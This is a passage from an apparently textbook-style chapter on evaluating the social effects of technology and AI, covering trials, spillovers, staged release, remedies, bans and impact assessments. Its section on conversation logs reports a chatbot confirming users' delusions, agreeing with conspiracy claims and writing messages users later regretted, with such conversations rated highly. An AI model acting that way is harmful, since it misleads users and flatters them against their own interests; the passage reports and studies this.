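Someone might object that this is paternalistic, because it overrides people's choices for their own good. If an adult understands the monitoring tool and prefers the $5,000 to unobserved time, an evaluator who calls the tool unacceptable seems to be claiming to know that person's interests better than they do. The objection is serious, because experts have often mistaken their own tastes for other people's welfare.

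The charge of paternalism does not apply to harm that falls on others. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to other people, but not merely for the adult's own good. A worker who likes the bonus cannot consent on behalf of a colleague with a bad back, so an evaluator who objects to the cameras for the colleague's sake is not being paternalistic towards the worker who wants them.

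A limit can also give people what they want but cannot get alone. Suppose the cameras are optional, but managers suspect anyone who refuses them of being lazy. Every worker might then accept the cameras while preferring that nobody had them. A ban would give these workers what they want, just as closing TikTok for everyone would suit the students who were willing to pay to have that done. This reply depends on evidence that people want the limit, and those who prefer the cameras would still be worse off.

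The capabilities standard also leaves room for choice, because it protects what people are able to do without requiring them to do it. A worker who could take unobserved breaks might still choose to work through them. It is much riskier to argue that people accept a machine only because they have got used to it. This is sometimes true, but an evaluator could say it about almost any preference they disliked.

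These replies do not cover every case. If a self-employed translator freely buys the same software to record their own working day, understands it and affects nobody else, the paternalism objection seems right. An evaluator can warn the translator about the drawbacks, but has little reason to call the software unacceptable.

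## Gathering evidence before and after release

The best evidence of what a machine does to people tends to arrive when it is hardest to act on. David Collingridge described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well. By the time the effects are plain, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

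The dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Some harms are obvious from the start, and governments took lead out of petrol long after motorists had come to depend on it. An evaluator can make the dilemma less severe by learning as much as possible before release and keeping the machine easy to change afterwards. Collingridge put more faith in the second approach because forecasts of social effects are so unreliable.

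### Testing the model, its users and the wider system

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide tests of AI into three layers. Capability tests examine the model alone, for example by counting its false answers. Human interaction tests examine people using the model, for example to see whether they believe the false answers. Systemic impact tests examine AI's effects on institutions, the economy or the environment, such as a loss of trust in the news.

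A result at one layer does not determine the result at another. A model that often gets facts wrong may mislead few people if the app prompts them to check, and a country with good fact-checkers may cope with many false stories. But an effect too small to notice in any one user can matter a lot across a society.

Before release, an evaluator can test the model and recruit people to try it, but can study its effects on society only indirectly, by making forecasts or looking at similar technologies. Someone assessing a companion chatbot might start with research on social media.

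Most tests cover only the model. Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found few at the other two layers. Even the capability layer had large gaps. Of 83 tests for stereotyped or unfair portrayals of people, 60 covered only text. They found four tests of any kind for AI-generated audio and none for video.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that most safety tests judge a single reply to a prompt that researchers wrote, and that those covering a longer conversation usually assume the user has bad intentions. These tests can show whether a chatbot will help a criminal, but not how it affects an ordinary person who talks to it every evening for a month.

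People who don't use the machine are even easier to miss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, and says studies of its effects on society should consider them too. Some problems appear only in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI agents that rely on out-of-date information.

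### A maths tutor that helped with practice but not with the exam

The most reliable way to learn how a machine affects its users is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the machine, so the groups should otherwise be alike. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023.

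In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on their own, and then they took an exam without help. The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had their notes and textbooks. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and gave hints instead of answers. The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated from the estimates in the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

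| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Measuring only practice scores would have made both tools look very successful.

Asking the students would not have corrected the mistake. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

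GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but its errors do not seem to explain much of the harm. Bastani and colleagues think the harm came mainly from students using it as a crutch. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but this may not prevent the harm, because a student can copy a correct answer without learning anything.

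The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial does not show how a year with either tool would affect students. Results also vary with the students and how they use AI. In an experiment with undergraduates, those who could use AI to study an unfamiliar topic did better on tests taken without it, immediately and a week later. By contrast, FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that AI leads students to skip the thinking that learning requires.

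### Four weeks with a chatbot

Changes in people's social lives take time to appear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic or anything they liked, which made nine groups.

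Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but also socialised slightly less. The trial cannot show that the chatbot caused either change, because every group used a chatbot. Holidays or the time of year could also have caused these changes.

The trial is better at comparing versions of the chatbot. Among people who spent equal time with it, those who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on it than those who used text. The difference in loneliness was only 0.03 to 0.04 on a 1-to-4 scale. Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison, because the voices led people to use the chatbot for longer. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, and any harm from the extra time is partly an effect of the voice.

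People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the trial, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have used the chatbot more because they had become lonelier. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers could randomly assign people to different daily time limits, with one group given no chatbot. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

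### How a trial can mistake a transfer for a gain

Even a perfect trial of individuals can give the wrong answer if users affect non-users. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and each has a 10% chance of being hired. A new tool then makes a user twice as likely to be hired as a non-user. If *k* applicants use it, a non-user's chance is 10/(100 + *k*) and a user's chance is 20/(100 + *k*).

| Applicants who use the tool | Chance for a user | Chance for a non-user |
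|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 50 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 90 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 10% | – |

In a trial that gives the tool to 50 of the 100 applicants, 13.3% of users and 6.7% of non-users will get a job. The tool seems to double people's chances, so a government might decide to give it to everyone. Each applicant's chance would then return to 10%. If the tool costs $50, the applicants will together have spent $5,000 without improving their chances.

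The trial correctly measured the difference between the two groups, but it was wrong to treat the non-users as if they lived in a world without the tool, because other people's use of it had already lowered their chances. Compared with the original 10%, users' chances rose by 3.3 percentage points and non-users' chances fell by 3.3. The trial violated an assumption that statisticians call "no interference", which is that one person's result does not depend on what other people receive.

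The example assumes that the number of jobs is fixed and that employers don't care whom they hire. If the tool helped employers find better workers, or helped firms grow and hire more people, it could do some good even when everyone used it. A spillover can also make a machine look less useful than it is. A vaccine protects unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of a disease, so comparing them with vaccinated people understates its benefit.

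Spillovers can pass between friends as well as competitors. Critch and Russell tell a fictional story about a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it. Its makers release a free version, and more than half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. One person might think about quitting a job and then forget. But when several friends get the same advice, they discuss it, find that the others are also tempted to quit, and leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial missed this effect because it had not recruited whole groups of friends.

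Advice from an AI system might be good for any one user but bad if millions follow it. Critch and Russell describe a bot that sends one person to Central Park for a pleasant lunch break, but a million copies of it would send a million people there at once. They suggest designing AI systems to account for how many copies are running.

### Randomising whole schools, firms or towns

Researchers can measure many spillovers by randomly assigning groups rather than individuals. Suppose 20 separate towns each have 100 applicants and 10 jobs. If everyone in 10 randomly chosen towns gets the tool and nobody in the others does, 10% of applicants find work whether or not their town has the tool, so the apparent gain from comparing individuals disappears.

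Adding towns where half the applicants get the tool shows that the other half lose out. Their chance of success is 6.7%, compared with 10% in towns without the tool, a spillover of 3.3 percentage points. Bruno Crépon and colleagues used this design in a French trial, published in 2013, of job-search help for unemployed young graduates. They varied the share of job seekers offered help across 235 local labour markets. Those offered help found stable jobs more often, but partly at the expense of those who were not.

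The drawback is that people in the same group tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. A trial of *N* people in groups of *m* is about as informative as a trial of *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) separate individuals, where *r* measures how alike people in the same group are. With 1,000 students in classes of 20 and *r* = 0.1, this is 1,000/2.9, or about 345. With the same students in ten schools of 100, it is only about 92. Trials of whole towns can therefore be expensive and still leave a lot of doubt.

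The groups also have to be large enough to contain the spillover. Bastani and colleagues randomised whole classes, so students with the chatbot could not easily pass its answers to classmates in the comparison group. But their trial could not show what would happen to competition for university places if every school in Turkey used the tutor. Town-level trials of a hiring tool would have a similar problem if people commuted between the towns. If a machine affects a worldwide market, there may be no unaffected group to compare with.

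### What conversation logs reveal

Trials are also too small to reveal rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 981 people has only about a 9% chance of including even one such case. Once the chatbot has ten million users, it will have harmed about 1,000 of them. Records of real use can help find these people.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models classified the conversations and wrote summaries of the patterns. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": a conversation might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

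Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

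In some conversations, Claude agreed at length that the user was the victim of a conspiracy. In others, users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then returned to say they regretted it and that it had not sounded like them. Signs that users had acted on a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. An evaluator who relied on users' ratings could draw the wrong conclusion, as with the students and their maths tutor. A company that trained its AI to earn those ratings might make the problem worse.

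The logs have serious limits as evidence of harm. Disempowerment potential is not itself harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's influence over a patient, which is dangerous only if misused. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell what users did next unless users mentioned it. Many people who regretted following the AI's advice would never have come back to say so, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low. On the other hand, someone who already believed in a conspiracy might have found people online to agree with them if Claude had not existed.

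The classification is also less precise than its agreement rate suggests. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a case that a human rated "moderate" and the AI rated "severe" would count as close agreement. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The AI or its use may have changed, or different people may have been giving feedback.

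Logs contain nothing about people who do not use the machine. If a lonely user talked to a chatbot at 3 a.m. instead of calling friends, the logs would show the conversation, but not whether the friends were relieved or sorry that the calls had stopped.

### Surveys, natural experiments and incident reports

A survey can include non-users as well as users. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

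As in the chatbot trial, loneliness could lead to AI use, result from it, or both. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the same survey, adds that digital contact more often supplements face-to-face relationships than replaces them. This is only mildly reassuring, because messaging a friend is different from talking to a machine.

Comparing users with non-users can also hide effects that spread to non-users. Suppose 20% of the young people in a town were lonely before AI companions arrived. A few years later, 25% of users are lonely because they go out less, and 25% of non-users are lonely because their friends go out less. A survey comparing the two groups would find no difference, even though loneliness had risen by a quarter. Surveying the same people before and after the companions arrived would reveal the rise, but not its cause.

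A natural experiment can help establish the cause. It is an event that gives some people access to a machine, or takes it away, for reasons that have little to do with their characteristics. The Israeli army's order to leave rifles on base was one. Governments and companies create others when they block an AI product or launch it in one place before another. Italy, for example, blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023.

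Suppose the loneliness rate rises from 20% to 25% in a town where a chatbot has launched, and from 20% to 23% in a similar town where it has not. The estimated effect of the chatbot is 5 − 3 = 2 percentage points. This calculation assumes that loneliness would have risen by the same amount in both towns without the chatbot, which is doubtful if the company chose to launch where it expected many lonely customers. The effect can also look smaller than it is if people in the second town get around a block on using the chatbot.

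Incident reports are quicker to collect, and several public databases contain them. One well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible and show how it happened. But nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and the number of reports can rise because of publicity as well as harm.

The *Singapore Consensus* cites two figures that show the difference between counting discovered cases and asking the people affected. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds images of child abuse online, estimated that realistic AI videos of such abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. That percentage does not show how many children the videos harmed. UNICEF's estimate gives a better idea of that number: 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. A survey of an image generator's customers would probably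 miss these children, because they may never have used one.

Harms that are slow or spread across many people may produce no incident report. For example, nobody files a report when 100 applicants each pay $50 for a tool that leaves their chances unchanged.

### What developers publish

Outside researchers can run surveys and some trials, but only the developer has the logs, the energy bills and the records of how it paid the people who labelled its data. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined how much of this information developers make public. They read 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most by independent researchers.

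The researchers scored each source for detail on bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the treatment of data workers. A source scored 0 for reporting no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results without enough explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations averaged 2.64. Only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned data workers.

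The comparison probably makes the independent researchers look better than it should, because a release report gets a zero for every subject it leaves out, while a paper about bias is not marked down for ignoring electricity use. The scores also measure how detailed a report is, not how good the evaluation was. But the difference in scoring does not explain why developers' reporting on bias and the environment has declined over time. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests in detail for several early models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

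One of 10 people interviewed at organisations that develop models said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by law. Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental impacts because they do not want to look bad. Some gaps in evaluation are easier to justify, because nobody has yet developed reliable ways to measure certain effects. Reuel and colleagues suggest protecting developers who report problems in good faith, so that honesty does not put them at a disadvantage.

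Even full marks on this scale would leave most of a societal-impact evaluation undone, because Reuel and colleagues looked only at properties of the models. They left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of power, which depend on how people use the models.

### Treating release as an experiment

If trials miss spillovers and nobody can predict a machine's effects on a whole society, its release is in practice an experiment on that society. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, proposes judging it as one. The evaluator asks whether it is acceptable to try the technology out in this way, since nobody can yet know whether the technology itself is acceptable. The conditions for an acceptable experiment come from the principles that protect people in medical research, and *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* counts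 responsibility as an additional principle.

| Principle | What it requires of a release |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Learn what you can by safer means first, contain the risks, expand gradually, monitor the effects, and be able and willing to change course or stop |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect a benefit to society |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform people, get approval from a democratically legitimate body, and let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it |
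| Justice | Protect vulnerable people, share risks and benefits fairly, and undo harm or compensate for it |
| Responsibility | Settle who runs, monitors, changes and stops the experiment |

It is hard to let people withdraw when the machine affects those who don't use it. If someone sees less of a friend who uses a companion chatbot, only that friend can delete the chatbot. Approval by a public body matters because it gives non-users some say, though it is not the same as each person's consent.

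Another objection is that "experiment" is too generous a word for a product release. Scientists control the conditions in a laboratory, but a company controls very little when it releases a product worldwide. *Editors' Overview* cites the philosopher Peter Kroes's argument that control loses its usual meaning when the experiment involves a whole society. A company could also call any careless launch an experiment. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* requires that an experiment aim at learning something and that people be able to halt it, adjust it or withdraw. A worldwide launch that has no comparison group and cannot be reversed would meet neither requirement.

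A release that meets these conditions needs a written plan. Suppose a company wants to launch a companion chatbot in a country where nobody has one. It first offers the chatbot in 10 towns picked at random from a list of 20, and uses the other 10 for comparison. The table gives possible indicators and invented limits.

| Indicator | People surveyed | Point at which the company stops expanding |
|---|---|---|
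| Often lonely | Users and non-users | 2 percentage points more than in the comparison towns |
| Evenings spent with friends | Non-users | 10% fewer than in the comparison towns |
| Tried to stop using the chatbot and failed | Users | More than 5% of users |

These limits should be set before anyone has seen the results. Once the chatbot has a million paying customers, the company will be tempted to call any figure acceptable. Its critics, meanwhile, could check 50 indicators and publicise the worst one. Someone who does not profit from the chatbot should have the power to enforce the limits.

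Checking often can cause false alarms. If a harmless chatbot has a 5% chance of crossing a limit each month, and the months are independent, it has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of crossing it at least once in a year. The evaluator can require a larger difference or the same result two months in a row, but will then react more slowly to a real harm.

The plan should also cover what to do if the chatbot works well. If it clearly made people less lonely or prevented suicides, keeping it out of the comparison towns for another year would harm the people who live there, so a longer experiment is not always the more cautious choice. Medical researchers sometimes end a trial early for this reason and offer everyone the treatment.

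Stopping may not undo the effects, and van de Poel considers it unrealistic to demand that all the consequences of an AI system be reversible. The company could switch off the chatbot quickly, but users who had grown attached to it would lose a companion, and a choir that had closed for lack of singers would not automatically reopen. The plan might therefore require the company to give users several months' notice and help pay for other services.

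Measurements in ten towns also cannot show every effect the chatbot would have across a country. Like the delays on the link road, some effects might appear only once many more people used the chatbot. The company would have to repeat the measurements as it expanded, and keep some towns without the chatbot for as long as it needed a comparison.

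## Deciding whether to ban, restrict, redesign or allow

Suppose loneliness rises past the agreed limit in the ten towns where the company launched its chatbot. The company stops expanding, but someone still has to decide whether people may keep using the chatbot, and on what terms. There are many options between a ban and unrestricted sale.

The Old Order Amish, a group of Christian communities in North America, often choose an option between banning a technology and allowing it freely. Many of their congregations worry that a telephone in the house would replace visits between neighbours, but accept that people sometimes need to call a doctor or a customer. So they keep telephones out of their homes and share one in a small shed nearby, where members can make urgent calls but long chats are inconvenient.

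### What each remedy does to people's options

The remedies differ in what they do to the option set. The table applies them to the companion chatbot.

| Remedy | Effect on the option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Removes it | No company may offer the chatbot | Everyone loses the benefits |
| Licence | Limits who has it | Only clinics may offer it | Some people who need it cannot get it |
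| Delay or fee | Raises its cost | Companies pay a tax on each hour of use | Poorer users feel it most |
| Redesign | Replaces it with a different option | The chatbot never sends the first message | Users may switch to a rival that does |
| Compensation | Leaves it alone and pays those who lose | The company funds evening activities in the town | The harm continues |
| Permission under review | Leaves it open for now | Permission expires after two years unless a regulator renews it | People may come to depend on it |

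Redesign is often the best remedy to try first because it can remove a harm and keep most of the benefit. For example, the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores, but the maths tutor that gave hints instead of answers did not. But a redesign helps only if the harm comes from a feature that users can do without. If people see less of their friends because the chatbot is good company, a redesign may be able to fix this only by making the chatbot worse company.

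Compensation makes the most sense when a machine produces large gains and the losers are easy to find. In 1970 the economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler calculated that the gains from the tomato harvester could have replaced the lost wages of displaced farm workers and still left a large surplus. But the workers did not receive this money. An evaluator should count compensation only if someone has a duty to pay it, because the losers gain nothing from money that the winners could pay but don't.

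### Matching the remedy to the harm

A collective action problem needs a rule that binds everyone, because a skipper who gives up the new net alone only loses income. The rule can be a ban, a fee, a limit on the number of nets or a compulsory lock that stops fishing at the quota. Compensation from public funds would not help, because each skipper would take the money and keep the net. Making the skippers themselves pay for the damage their nets do would work as a fee.

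Irreversible harms should be addressed before release, because neither compensation nor a later ban can undo them. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision cannot be reversed and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who does not mind risk.

Choosing a remedy is harder when the harm is uncertain, because the best choice depends on whether people can stop the harm later and how they will learn about it. Suppose a machine has a 60% chance of doing good worth 10 a year and a 40% chance of doing harm worth 12 a year. The table shows the expected total over ten years if everyone learns after one year whether the machine does good or harm.

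| Policy | If withdrawing the machine ends the harm | If the harm continues regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Ban it permanently | 0 | 0 |
| Release it, and withdraw it if it proves harmful | +55.2 | +12 |
| Wait a year, and release it if it proves good | +54 | +54 |
| Give it to a tenth of people for a year, then decide | +54.1 | +49.8 |

Releasing the machine under review is slightly better than waiting if withdrawal ends the harm, but waiting is far better if the harm is permanent. A permanent ban is the worst option in both cases, even though the machine has a 40% chance of being harmful.

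Waiting helps only if evidence arrives from somewhere else, such as another country or a laboratory. If people can learn only by using the machine, waiting a year postpones the gamble and lowers its value from 12 to 10.8. If the harm would be permanent, the limited release is then the best choice, with a value of 49.8. That value holds only if a tenth of the population is enough to reveal the effect. In the link road example, a trial with half the drivers would have given the wrong answer.

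Permission under review works better if it expires automatically, because the company then has to show that the product should stay on the market. Otherwise, people who suffer harm have to organise and persuade a government to act against an established product.

American drug regulators have tried something similar, and their experience shows that a review does little if nobody enforces the deadline. During the AIDS epidemic, patients who expected to die before trials ended demanded access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, provided that the companies completed further trials. Many patients got drugs sooner, but the trials often ran late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete trials, and that 35 of those had trials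 past their planned completion dates.

### What a refusal costs

The most obvious drawback of refusing a machine is losing the good it would have done. If a diagnostic tool would save 200 lives a year, a two-year delay would lead to 400 deaths that the tool could have prevented. The delay may still be right if it prevents something worse, but the evaluator should compare those deaths with the harm the delay would prevent. Officials have a reason to neglect the deaths from delay, because the public will blame them for a tool that kills patients but rarely for a delay.

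A refusal can also give rivals an advantage. Suppose the 100 boats in the fishing example belong to two countries, and one country bans the new net. Each net still in use brings its owner 10 and costs every boat 0.2. The table shows the yearly change compared with before the net existed.

| Boats under the ban | Each boat under the ban | Each rival boat | All boats together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −10 | −1,000 |
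| 20 | −16 | −6 | −800 |
| 50 | −10 | 0 | −500 |
| 80 | −4 | +6 | −200 |

Every ban reduces the total damage. But a country with 20 boats makes its own skippers worse off by acting alone, one with 50 gains nothing, and only a country with more than half the boats benefits. This is a good argument for seeking an agreement, but it does not apply to every machine. If a country bans chatbots that make its own people lonely, its people benefit even if every other country allows the chatbots.

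Some people will keep using a banned machine in secret. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking in the United States fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition in 1920, then rose to 60–70% of that level over the next several years. Those who still drank had no protection against poisonous liquor. Similarly, people can run a downloaded AI model on their own computers, where no company keeps logs and no regulator can require a safer design. A ban on selling the model would mainly stop casual users. That may be enough if the harm depends on how many people use it, but it would do little to stop a few determined criminals.

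### Machines that the law rejects whatever the control

Governments have already banned some machines regardless of how well people control them. In October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol that prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye and forbids countries to transfer them to anyone. The protocol makes no exception for a soldier who can aim such a laser precisely, understands what it does and takes full responsibility for using it.

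The main argument against the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons was that blinding an enemy is better than killing one. Supporters of the ban replied that armies would use lasers in addition to guns, so many blinded soldiers would be extra casualties rather than people spared from death. Whether one method replaces another or adds to it is also a question with suicide methods and drone strikes. In 1995 nobody had battlefield data to answer it for lasers, but governments banned the weapons anyway because the injury was severe and permanent and the weapons could have spread quickly.

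The protocol is narrow. It does not prohibit countries from possessing the weapons, and it permits lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind them as a side effect of a legitimate military use. Few armies had much invested in blinding lasers, so most gave up little when the ban was agreed. The protocol shows that governments can agree to such a rule, but a weapon that armies already relied on would be much harder to ban.

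Article 5 of the EU's AI Act originally prohibited eight practices, most of them regardless of human oversight. For instance, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, even if a trained manager checks every result. Human involvement matters in one case, crime prediction. The Act prohibits using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality, but allows AI to support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

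In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a large company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

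The new rules combine a ban with compulsory redesign. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits companies from selling a system intended for making such material. It also prohibits them from selling a general image generator that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make it, if the generator lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse. A person who uses an unsafe generator for lawful pictures does not break the rule, and companies may still develop the underlying ability to make images.

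The European Parliament and Council justified these bans partly by the systems' effects on society. They warned that the systems "enable abuse at scale" and risk making sexual violence against children seem normal. They also acknowledged that the bans restrict free expression and business, but defended them as closely tailored.

Still, blinding lasers and nudification apps are mostly evidence about Robbins's first question, whether the machine's function is acceptable, because even a single use of either is wrong. It is harder to decide about a machine whose uses look harmless one at a time. Another part of Article 5 covers a case closer to this. It prohibits building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, partly because the practice adds to a feeling of mass surveillance, which copying one photograph could hardly do.

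An even clearer example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which led countries to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The owner of a spray can had full control of it, and no single can noticeably damaged the ozone layer, but governments acted because of the total damage from all these products.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also bans blinding lasers through a protocol. The talks have focused on human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit machines killing without human control or accountability.

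The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and countries will then decide whether it should be binding. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention makes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block one.

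*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was scaled back during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account comes from reports of closed meetings.

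The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Unlike the laser protocol, which bans a type of weapon, even a strong treaty on human control would not limit how much the weapons are used. An army could comply by having qualified people approve each target, and still attack a thousand targets a day. The treaty would reduce total harm more if it also limited what kinds of target the weapons may attack, where and for how long. Human control is also harder to verify than a ban, because an inspector cannot tell from a drone how long an officer thought before approving its target.

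Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. When the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, a group of countries negotiated a separate ban and signed it the next year. More than 160 countries joined and have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew, saying they needed mines to defend themselves.

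### What official assessments ask

Most machines are not on any list of banned products, so the decision depends on an impact assessment, a formal procedure for stating and weighing a system's effects on people. Four prominent procedures for AI differ in who is responsible and what happens if the result is bad.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm it could cause, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

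The obligation was due to start in August 2026, but the amending law postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft questionnaire is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Lawmakers justified the wider delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the amendments as a whole roll back protection for fundamental rights.

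The assessment includes people who never use the system, such as benefit claimants whom it scores. But each organisation examines only its own use. If 30 councils buy the same fraud detection software, they may produce 30 assessments, none of which examines what happens to a family that moves between these councils and is wrongly flagged in each one. Article 27 also requires an assessment of harms but not benefits, so the assessment cannot show what people would lose if a council refused the software.

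Human oversight does not excuse an organisation from the assessment required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which must describe that oversight. It can, however, affect whether a system counts as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems from that category if they only do preparatory work or improve something a person has already finished, unless they profile people. A system outside the category needs no Article 27 assessment.

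The organisation makes its own decision and sends the results to a national authority. Article 27 does not require it to give up a system that scores badly. However, another part of the Act lets the authority demand changes or withdrawal if a system endangers people's rights, even if it meets all the other requirements.

Effects on different rights are difficult to combine. Mantelero's (2026) guidance note for researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, covers how to assess such effects, though it is advice and not an official EU position. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the note uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right and does not average across rights. Averaging can hide a severe harm. A system that scores 1, 1, 1 and 4 for its harm to four rights would average 1.75, lower than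 a system that scores 2 on all of them.

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system that makes or helps to make administrative decisions about people. It adds up points for risk and sorts systems into four levels, which reflect effects on ecosystems and on individuals and communities, including their rights, health and economic interests. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without a human, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper levels.

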